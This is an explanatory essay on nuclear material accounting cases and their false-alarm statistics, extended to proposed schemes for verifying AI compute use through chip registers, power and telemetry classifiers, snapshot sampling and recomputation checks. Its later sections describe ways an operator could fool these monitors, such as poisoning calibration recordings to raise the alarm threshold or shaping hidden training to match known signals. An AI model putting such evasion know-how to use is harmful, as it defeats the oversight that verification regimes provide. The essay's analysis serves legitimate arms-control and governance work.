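Lyman argued that the Agency was reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, so some stayed open for years or even decades. The best-documented example comes from a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan.

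### Plutonium in the gloveboxes at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai makes mixed-oxide fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, the staff noticed that plutonium powder was collecting in the gloveboxes. The operator, the state-owned company PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on an instrument that could measure this hold-up from outside the gloveboxes. The instrument's overall uncertainty was about 15%.

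By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. If the 15% is one standard deviation and the instrument had found all 69 kg in the gloveboxes, the measurement's standard deviation would have been about 10 kg. The true hold-up could then have been 17 kg lower at the usual 95% confidence level. Kuperman and colleagues explain that the Agency could not rule out the diversion of at least one significant quantity from these measurements alone.

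The Agency wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC refused. The dispute remained unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut the plant down, recover the material and replace the old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

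At least 59 kg of the missing plutonium had therefore been in the plant all along. The remainder could have exceeded one significant quantity. This partial answer came more than two years after the publicity, whereas the Agency's goal was to detect the diversion of such material within one month.

Tokai also had a problem with scrap left over from decades of fuel research and production. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in it at 100 to 150 kg. Much of the scrap was impure, and the neutron counter developed for it had errors of 10 to 50% on heavily contaminated material. Even at 10%, the standard deviation for 150 kg would be 15 kg, so the smallest reliably detectable loss under the 3.29σ rule would be about 49 kg. The Agency wanted PNC to purify the scrap so that a laboratory could analyse it, and in 1998 it announced a five-year programme to do so.

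### More plutonium than expected at Cadarache

A mixed-oxide fuel plant at Cadarache in southern France had similar problems. Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, inspected the plant under its own safeguards system. In 2002 it reported an "unacceptable amount" of material unaccounted for in the plant's plutonium, and high values again in 2003. Investigators later attributed the 2002 finding to differences between the inspectors' and the operator's measurements and to poor records of old material. By September 2004 Euratom had accepted the operator's explanation.

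The plant closed that year. Its operator, Areva, estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. In October 2009, during dismantling, France's atomic energy commission announced that workers had already collected 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The nuclear safety authority ordered the work to stop.

Kuperman and colleagues describe this as an underestimate of almost five significant quantities, but that was the projected total. The underestimate was 31 kg, or just under four significant quantities. This is still a large error, and it shows that an operator can be wrong about hold-up in either direction. At Tokai, the question was whether the gloveboxes held as much plutonium as the operator assumed, whereas at Cadarache they held several times more.

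Unrecorded hold-up makes MUF too high, so it may have contributed to the earlier discrepancies at Cadarache. If so, Euratom closed its inquiry in 2004 without finding an important cause. The published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out, because they do not show how much of the hold-up was already there in 2002.

### A shortfall of 206 kg

In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a much larger discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Since opening in 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel it received was estimated to contain. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3% of all the plutonium that had gone through the plant, which implies a total of about 7,000 kg.

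A few months later Japan revised the unexplained amount to 59 kg:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Stuck to pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Unexplained | 59 kg |

The figure for decay is plausible. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years. If it made up 10% of the plutonium, 29 kg of it would decay in less than a year, and spent fuel often waits longer than that before reprocessing. The figures for waste and cladding are harder to accept. Kuperman and colleagues, as well as Lyman, asked how Japan could have calculated them so precisely when instruments measure plutonium in these materials so poorly.

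Whether the remaining 59 kg is suspicious depends on how the errors combined over 25 years. Suppose each year's comparison had an error of 1%. If the same systematic error persisted every year, the standard deviation of the total would be 70 kg, and 59 kg would be unremarkable. If the errors were independent from year to year and the annual amounts were equal, the standard deviation would be only 14 kg, and 59 kg would be more than four times that.

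The original 206 kg was about three standard deviations on the first assumption and almost 15 on the second, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A constant bias is more plausible. The amount of plutonium in spent fuel is estimated before anyone dissolves the fuel and measures it, and an estimate that was always 2% too high would account for 140 kg.

### The leak at THORP

At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, the missing material had in fact leaked out of the process. The plant dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and measured the liquid in one of two suspended tanks before separating the plutonium and uranium. Stirring the liquid made the tanks move, and the movement gradually cracked a feed pipe. The leak probably began around July 2004 and grew much worse around 15 January 2005.

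Staff found the leak on 20 April, after 83,000 litres of liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. Lyman reports that the liquid contained 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, give 22 tonnes and 160 kg. Both plutonium figures are at least 20 significant quantities. The leak injured nobody, and the operator later recovered the liquid.

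The plant's main accounting check compared the material in the incoming fuel with the amount recovered, a comparison known as the shipper-receiver difference. The normal margin was ±0.45%. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, summarised the operator's inquiry, which found a series of missed warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for the first affected batch of fuel | Staff thought it too small to matter |
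| 28 August 2004 | 50 grams of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's drainage sump | A computer link was down, and the result did not reach decision-makers |
| November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a second sump | No recorded action |
| 15 January 2005 | Liquid level and temperature rise in the cell | Operators did not normally monitor the temperature |
| February 2005 | 61 grams per litre in the second sump | No recorded action |
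| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for the second batch | Staff suspected a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Differences of 3.9% and 9% in the final results for the first and third batches | Managers requested a camera inspection |

The first accounting result, a difference of 0.59%, was ambiguous. If the margin of ±0.45% represents two standard deviations, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 110 batches. If it represents three, this would happen about once in 12,000 batches. The 3% result was nearly seven times the margin, and an independent check confirmed it, but the plant kept running. Preliminary figures for the third batch showed no significant loss, so the staff concluded that only the second batch was affected. They found the leak 34 days after the 3% result.

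The staff interviewed for the inquiry had believed that a loss this large must be a paperwork error. When real losses are rare, it makes sense to check the paperwork first. The mistake was to keep blaming the paperwork, and not look in the sump, after an independent check had confirmed the result.

The instrument that should have detected liquid in the sump had been unreliable for years. In the eight months to March 2005, it raised more than 100 low-level alarms. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), operators investigated only two. Livens and Bodel call this an "alarm-tolerant culture" and report that the instrument had been in a low-level alarm state for 85% of its operating time since 2000.

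Only a high-level alarm indicated that the pipe was leaking. A low-level alarm meant that operators needed to add acid to the sump, because the instrument needed some there to work properly. When the pipe leaked, the instrument was stuck and showed a normal level. The operators therefore tolerated repeated signs that their leak detector was not working properly, rather than ignoring a hundred leak warnings.

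The staff had already found a similar leak in 1998, from a pipe in another cell. It had apparently gone on for years despite evidence from the sump. An internal investigation made 28 recommendations, but the operator kept no formal record of whether anyone carried them out.

World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* recounts that accountancy finally revealed the 2005 leak. Detection was slow partly because the calculations could take more than a month after a batch was finished. Livens and Bodel note that the accounting system was designed to verify non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant.

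Near-real-time accountancy did not provide an earlier warning. In 2001 the plant's owner and Euratom had described the system as "fully operational", a claim Lyman called a bluff. The liquid escaped before it reached the tank where the staff measured it, which may be a simpler explanation for the missed warning. A balance that starts with this measurement cannot show the loss, however often the operator closes it. Detecting the loss requires comparing the measurement with the amount in the incoming fuel.

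Lyman and Kuperman and colleagues also criticise Euratom, which had access to the operator's accounts and process data but apparently did not raise an alarm either. They conclude that a system that missed this loss for eight months might also miss a diversion. The comparison is fair on timeliness, but a diverter would probably try to falsify the records, whereas the leak left evidence in the accounts, the sumps and the cell temperature.

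The regulator allowed the plant to restart in January 2007, after 20 months. Nuclear Engineering International put the lost revenue at £1 million a day, which would come to about £600 million over that period. The US Department of Energy reported in 2005 that the cleanup was expected to cost more than $500 million. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching its site licence and paid a fine of £500,000.

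### Uranium waste in Iran

In 2011 inspectors at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Iran checked natural uranium metal and waste left over from experiments between 1995 and 2002. Their measurements differed from the operator's declaration by 19.8 kg. By August 2012 further analysis and explanations from Iran had reduced the discrepancy, but part of it was still unresolved in early 2013.

The 19.8 kg discrepancy was small, about 0.2% of one significant quantity of natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes. It mattered more than its size because of its possible connection with work that Iran had not declared, and a threshold in kilograms does not take such a connection into account.

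A later discrepancy at Iran's Uranium Conversion Facility involved waste from earlier undeclared activities. After many rounds of verification by the Agency, Iran admitted that the waste contained less uranium than declared, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The institute calls the original declaration false. Iran's admission shows that the figure was wrong, but not that the error was deliberate.

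Because an exaggerated waste figure can hide a shortfall elsewhere, measuring the waste was an important test of Iran's declarations.

The Agency also looked for undeclared uranium at other sites. The IAEA (2025) assessed that people at Lavisan-Shian had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes and processed the flakes chemically at least twice. Iran had not declared the activities or the material. A material balance alone could not have detected this, because the uranium was never entered in the accounts.

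In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The conversion facility was among those hit (IAEA, 2025). The Agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium. At the end of July 2025, it reminded Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the one-month standard (IAEA, 2026).

Inspectors still had no access to the damaged facilities in 2026. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reports that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" (the unbroken record that seals, cameras and inspections provide) over the material there. Without access, inspectors cannot measure the stock and close a balance, so they have no result to compare with an alarm threshold.

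### Causes other than chance

None of these inquiries concluded that random measurement errors had added up by chance. Most or all of the missing plutonium at the Tokai fuel plant was hold-up, and so was the unexpected plutonium at Cadarache. Japan attributed most of the 206 kg to waste and decay, THORP had a leak, and Iran's waste declaration was wrong.

Chance alarms may still be common. An unusually large random error often disappears when someone repeats the measurement and has little effect on the next balance, so few people outside the plant would hear of it. Hold-up and bias can add to the discrepancy year after year, which makes them much more likely to become public.

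The cases show that α can greatly understate how often an honest plant sets off alarms. At the Tokai fuel plant, 69 kg of plutonium accumulated over about six years, or roughly 11 kg a year. If the example plant lost 11 kg to unmeasured hold-up every year, a test with a stated α of 5% would raise an alarm in 91% of years. Reducing α to 1% would lower the figure only to 74%. Cleaning the equipment or measuring the hold-up properly would reduce these alarms far more.

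A false alarm can also cost much more than the inspectors' time. PNC spent the $100 million at Tokai on new gloveboxes as well as the search, but it might not have replaced the gloveboxes then without the dispute. Such expenses are a reason to set a higher threshold, but they also give operators a reason to resist the one step that could resolve an alarm.

Cleaning out a plant does not always resolve an alarm. In 1969 an American defence plant had a MUF of more than 40 kg of plutonium. The staff flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins, but recovered less than a tenth of that amount.

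Most of the evidence that tolerating alarms delays the discovery of real losses comes from THORP. If someone had acted on the sump sample of 28 August 2004, the operator could have found the leak almost eight months earlier, before the pipe broke in January 2005. A lower accounting threshold would probably have helped less, since the staff did not stop the plant even when the accounting difference was nearly seven times the normal margin.

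At the Tokai fuel plant, the Agency asked for the right investigation of the discrepancy but could not make the operator, PNC, carry it out. Lyman's complaint about reluctance to escalate is partly justified here, because PNC agreed only after the case became public. But if the Agency had accused Japan of diversion in 1994, it would have been wrong about most of the plutonium, and probably all of it. A firm deadline for opening the gloveboxes would have been better than either an accusation or an open-ended negotiation.

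### What the Agency publishes

These cases are a poor guide to how often alarms occur, because the Agency does not publish the number of alarms at each plant. The Tokai fuel case became public through an advocacy group. Kuperman and colleagues give the size of each discrepancy but not the plant's σMUF, and without that value a large discrepancy can look more serious than it is.

In February 2005, an audit at Sellafield, the site that includes THORP, showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, almost four significant quantities. The figure attracted a lot of attention, but a plant that processed 3,000 kg a year and just met the 1% standard would have a σMUF of 30 kg, so a MUF of this size would be unremarkable there. The company insisted that no material had left its plants without authorisation. When the figure came out, a real loss several times larger was still collecting on the floor at THORP.

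A rough calculation suggests that most false alarms never became public. In 2000 the Agency had 51 reprocessing, enrichment, conversion and fuel fabrication plants under safeguards. If each closed one balance a year with an α of 5%, they would produce two or three false alarms a year, or about 64 in 25 years. With an α of 1%, the total would be about 13. The real number could be higher, because the Agency tests several statistics and some plants have more than one material balance area. Only a handful of cases became public, so inspectors and operators must have resolved most of the others, or left them open, without publicity.

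The closest thing to a published performance record is the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the Agency prepares each year for its member states. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from a Washington think tank, compares the editions for 2000, 2010 and 2015. The table adds up its figures for plants that handle bulk material:

| Type of plant | Quantity goal fully met, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 | 2015 |
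|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 | Not reported |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 11 of 14 | Not reported |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 41 of 52 | Not reported |

The quantity goal covers the inspection work needed to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity during the balance period. Missing it means inspectors did not complete all of that work, which is not evidence of diversion. The 2010 figures combine quantity and timeliness, so the table does not show whether performance improved or declined.

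The 2000 edition also reported a separate timeliness goal. To meet it fully, inspectors had to carry out their checks on time and resolve anomalies within set periods. All 38 conversion and fuel fabrication plants met this goal, as did eight of the nine enrichment plants and three of the four reprocessing plants. These results suggest that overdue anomalies were uncommon that year, but we cannot tell from them how many anomalies there were or what caused them. They also do not mean that every measurement problem had been solved, since the programme to purify the scrap at Tokai was then only in its second or third year.

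The 2000 edition gave the reason for each missed goal without naming the plant or the country. Later editions dropped this analysis. FDD attributes some of the changes to the move towards evaluating each state as a whole, but argues that they made it harder to see how the Agency's inspection results support its conclusions. The Agency has to protect confidential information, but it could publish the number of alarms, their causes and the time taken to resolve them without identifying anyone, as the 2000 edition did for missed goals.

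The Agency's public annual statement gives conclusions for states, not results for individual balances. Nuclear Engineering International reports that for 2024 the Agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It excluded the other 15 because they had an outdated form of agreement, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that limits what inspectors can verify. The exclusions had nothing to do with unexplained losses, so the figure of 175 cannot be used to estimate how many alarms the Agency investigated.

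## What monitoring of AI compute would measure, and with what error rates

An AI model's abilities depend partly on how much computation its developer uses for training, the process of adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argued that governments could use these chips to verify rules on AI development. Companies or states in a race may do too little safety testing because they expect their rivals to, even if all of them would prefer to be more careful. They could agree to limit large training runs or to test the resulting models, but each would want evidence that the others were complying. A large stock of chips is harder to hide than code or data because it is expensive, needs a lot of power and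 cooling, and comes from a small number of factories.

Such an agreement could set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as an amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to verify all compute above it. The threshold can be a processing speed or a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

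As of December 2026, no international agreement to monitor AI compute appears to be in force. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) both treat such agreements as a future possibility. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a domestic precedent, a US executive order that from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The error rates reported so far therefore come from experiments and simulations, not from inspections under an agreement.

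### Chip registers and location checks

Shavit proposed an international register that would record each chip's serial number at the factory and its owner after every sale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would compare the chips at a site with the register, and a missing or unlisted chip would count as an alarm.

Counting chips involves no measurement error, but the records can still be wrong. Staff might replace or sell a chip without reporting it, or copy a serial number incorrectly. Shavit suggested an investigation if an owner lost a large number of chips, but didn't say how many or give a false-alarm rate.

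The register would also have gaps, because manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023 and governments may be unable to locate many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips works only to the extent that it covers the world's stock, but leaves estimating that coverage to other work.

A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 km away. A late reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy computer can also delay it. The server can reduce false alarms by repeating the test and using only the fastest reply. Even so, if it checked 100,000 chips a day with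 a false-alarm probability of 0.01% per chip, it would raise about ten false alarms a day.

### Telling training from other work

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing whether it is training an AI model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling. Shavit wrote in 2023 that there was no straightforward way to tell, but several studies have since tested possible methods.

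These methods rely on physical differences between training and inference. During inference, a chip only calculates the model's output. During training, it also calculates how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as calculating the output, and then updates them.

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. A random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, labelled each 30-second window as training or other work. It was right 98.2% of the time. They report this as its accuracy on undisguised work, but the 1,396 runs in the calculation must include nearly all of the 421 in which they had disguised the training.

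An operator who controls the software could falsify these readings unless the chip's hardware protects them. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. This figure combines every kind of mistake, so it does not measure how often inference would cause a false alarm.

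Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe to test whether a chip was doing its declared work. The inspector first records that work, which in this experiment consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. A program then scores each new five-second window by how much it differs from the recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in a separate set of recordings of declared work, and an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are above it. Any undeclared work can set off this alarm, even if it has nothing to do with AI.

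*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. In a large training run, about once a second, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. The detector searches five-minute recordings for this cycle and can follow it if its frequency drifts. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

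The table shows the reported error rates and what they would mean for a day of continuous monitoring.

| Test | False alarms | Training detected | False alarms per day at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 3.06% of 30-second windows | 98.9% of windows | 88 per chip |
| Kimpson, chip generating text | None in 0.475 hours | All 188 episodes hidden in declared inference | 0 per chip (95% upper bound: 151) |
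| Kimpson, idle chip | 1 in 8.35 hours | – | 3 per chip (95% upper bound: 14) |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | 1% of five-minute windows, by design | At least 96% of windows with undisguised training | 2.9 per data centre |

The figure of 88 false alarms is an average, and mistakes probably cluster in particular programs, so the number at a real site could be much higher or lower. As with diversion at a nuclear plant, few alarms would be genuine if training were rare. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their alarms were genuine, which implies that about 54% of the test windows contained training. If only one window in 1,000 contained training, about 3% of the alarms would be genuine. They point out that users can adjust the alarm threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to bother its customers.

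Kimpson's text-generation test was too short to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights. The method also depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the program flagged every window of prompt reading. When the recordings came from a single session, the program flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of that session.

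An incomplete set of recordings can also make the monitor miss training. In one test, the program learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. The program scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. An inspector could discover this fault by running known training on the chip, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of training windows, while the working one flagged all of them.

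Hidden training in the recordings used to set the threshold can have a similar effect. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones, which made training just over 5% of the total. The threshold was the score that the top 5% of windows exceeded, so it rose to the level of the training windows' scores, and detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero.

At a data centre, the detector responds to any strong regular cycle. Possible innocent causes include other software that repeats at a similar rate, large batches of inference, and the controllers that regulate a chip's power. Kimpson and colleagues measured one such controller signal on a real chip, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. Permitted small training runs could also cause alarms. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known signals for each facility, but an operator who knew the list could adjust hidden training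 to match a signal on it. They also mention devices that monitor data traffic between chips, but did not test any.

### Combining a day's results into one decision

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a data centre would have at least one false alarm on 94% of days, assuming independent windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows into a single test. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of simulated windows without a large training run that scored at least as high. They converted this into

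e = 1/(2√p)

and multiplied the e values together as the day went on. A p of 1% multiplies the total by 5, while a p of 50% multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the product first exceeds 1,000.

If there is no large training run and the windows are independent, e averages 1. By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a 0.1% chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the monitoring continues. The inspector can therefore check the product after every window without raising the false-alarm probability above 0.1%.

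In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is compatible with the intended 0.1%. Against the most effective disguise the researchers tried, it detected 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. A real data centre might have a higher false-alarm rate, because the same innocent cause could affect many windows in a row. The inspector would need to calibrate the test on recordings from that site.

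### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Shavit's scheme relies on snapshots taken at random times, so it does not require continuous monitoring. The chip's built-in software saves part of the chip's memory, including some of the weights of any model in training. It also stores a hash, a short code that is almost certainly unique to the snapshot. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes. The owner must then show which training run produced each snapshot.

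The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of m days is

s = (m/T) × ln β / ln(1 − q)

where q = H/(a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m)).

Here, H is the size of the training run in FLOP, T is its length in days, a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, C is the number of chips the owner has, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and β is the accepted chance of missing the run. The run needs H/(a × T) chips, and dividing by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The term in brackets is the chance that one of these chips saves at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. So q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, and the rest of the calculation works the same way as for sampling cans of plutonium.

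Suppose an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and spends a year on a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 314 chips at full speed. With a snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day monitoring period, 95% of these chips hold evidence, so q is 0.3%. To detect the run with 90% probability, inspectors need to check 771 chips over the year, or about 63 every 30 days. If the owner finishes the run in 30 days instead, it takes about 3,800 chips, and checking 62 chips in that time gives the same 90% probability. Spreading the work over a year therefore barely changes the inspection rate needed.

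Shavit calculated the number of inspections a year for training runs of different sizes, also for a detection probability of 90%:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |

A snapshot proves a violation only if the run had already passed the legal limit when the chip saved the snapshot. The guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least twice the limit, and H is the amount of calculation done after the run passes the limit. Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, because a run of the same size uses fewer chips. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections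 a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector, that would require 232 people, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021.

Inspectors could raise false alarms over what they find, such as a repair that looks like tampering or a snapshot whose training records are lost. Shavit gives no rate for either. Choosing chips at random causes no false alarms by itself.

### Repeating part of a declared training run

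The owner must keep a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved weights. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would repeat only selected segments. For each segment, they would start from one set of saved weights, train the model on the same data and compare the result with the next saved set. The idea comes from earlier research on how developers can prove that they trained a model.

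Even an honest run does not repeat exactly, because small differences in how the hardware calculates add up. The check therefore accepts a segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a tolerance, ε, which acts as the alarm threshold.

Shavit does not give a value for ε, which depends on the hardware and the length of the segment. Shavit also requires inspectors to accept an honest transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁. This makes δ₁ the upper limit on the false-alarm probability, but Shavit describes it only as "small". Finding a reliable and efficient method for verifying transcripts was still an open problem.

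The false-alarm probability of each check matters because there would be many checks. If each of the 771 inspected chips led to one independent transcript check with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, an honest owner would face at least one false alarm in 54% of years. Reducing that to 5% of years would require a false-alarm probability of about 0.007% per check.

### Recomputing sampled outputs

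Inspectors could also check an operator's declarations by rerunning a sample of the declared inference requests. Two methods from 2025 do this to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Both require access to the model's weights.

Even when an operator is honest, its machines can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers. The result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, which changes with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the next word it calculated to be most likely.

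*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from inside the model. For every 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of output, the operator stores a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. The inspector recomputes these values and compares their exponents, which give each number's rough size, and their remaining digits. More than 38 mismatched exponents at the usual 16-bit precision count as an alarm, as do large differences in the remaining digits.

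In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly changing the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. They therefore reported no false alarms and no missed changes. However, they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in these experiments, so the result is not an independent test. The comparison of chips used 400 prompts, and even in an independent test, that many prompts without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.75% per prompt, at 95% confidence. Ong and colleagues also warn that users might find prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, which would cause an honest operator to fail the check.

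Karvonen and colleagues mainly compare the output itself. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, but more than 98% of tokens match when the inspector uses the same random seed, the number that determines the random sequence. For the others, the inspector measures how strongly their own calculation favours a different token from the operator's. The inspector averages these scores over a batch of tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold, which is set using results from machines known to be honest.

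The researchers tested three models with about a million tokens per configuration, and measured detection at false-positive rates of up to 1% per batch. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly detect a model with weights compressed to four bits each. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at eight-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The choice of honest machines used to set the tolerance affects what the test can detect. For one model, combining results from two types of chip widened the tolerance so much that the standard score could not reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. When both sides used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. One common software package differed from the reference about as much as the eight-bit change did, so the researchers left it out when they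 set the main tolerance. An honest operator using that package might set off an alarm, but including the package would have made the eight-bit change harder to detect.

A matching output is evidence that the declared model produced it, but it does not show what else the chip was doing. To check for other work, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with a measurement of the chip's total activity, such as its power draw. Kimpson reports that repeating the declared work allows a much tighter limit on how much hidden calculation the measured power could have supported.

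## Designing alarms for AI compute on the nuclear model

Inspectors could calculate a compute balance by adding up the measured activity of every chip at a site and subtracting the work that the owner declared. This balance is the counterpart of MUF, except that a positive result means the chips did more than the owner declared, not that something is missing. It will almost never be exactly zero, so the parties to an agreement would have to settle in advance what they want to detect, how accurately they can measure, where to set the threshold and what to do when a result exceeds it.

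### Amount, time and probabilities

The nuclear goals are based on the amount of material needed to make a weapon, and AI has no agreed equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the revoked US order set its reporting limit at 10²⁶. Both thresholds relied on developers to report their own figures.

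Any such amount would also go out of date. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect violations to become easier as chips become faster and more numerous and algorithms more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a limit of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. The IAEA lists its significant quantities in a glossary that has no legal status, so changing the values does not require a new treaty. An AI agreement could likewise keep its figure in a technical annex, with a fixed date for each review.

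The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly someone could finish a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of capacity, could complete 10²⁵ operations in three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Someone who diverts plutonium still has to turn it into weapon components, but a developer can use or copy a model as soon as training ends. The alarm should therefore come during the run, so an annual balance alone is not enough. Baker and colleagues note that the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to its frequency, and that saving a few hours achieves little if the parties then need days to clarify the result.

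The 1977 probabilities would be a reasonable starting point. With a yearly α of 5% per site, 100 monitored sites would cause an average of five needless inquiries a year. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat the required certainty as a political choice and point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They also ask how much it matters if a perfect system covers only 80% of a state's chips. It could matter a great deal, since a state that wanted to cheat would use the other 20%.

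### The balance of a 100,000-chip site

In a year the site performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations

If the standard deviation of the balance is 1% of this total, or 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, an α of 5% gives an alarm threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁵. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations is almost eight standard deviations, so the test is practically certain to detect it. A run of 10²⁵ is only 0.8 standard deviations, and the test detects it about 20% of the time.

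The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Standard deviation of the balance | Detection of 10²⁵ operations | Detection of 10²⁶ operations | Run detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 95% | over 99% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1% | 20% | over 99% | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 7% | 48% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 6% | 20% | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

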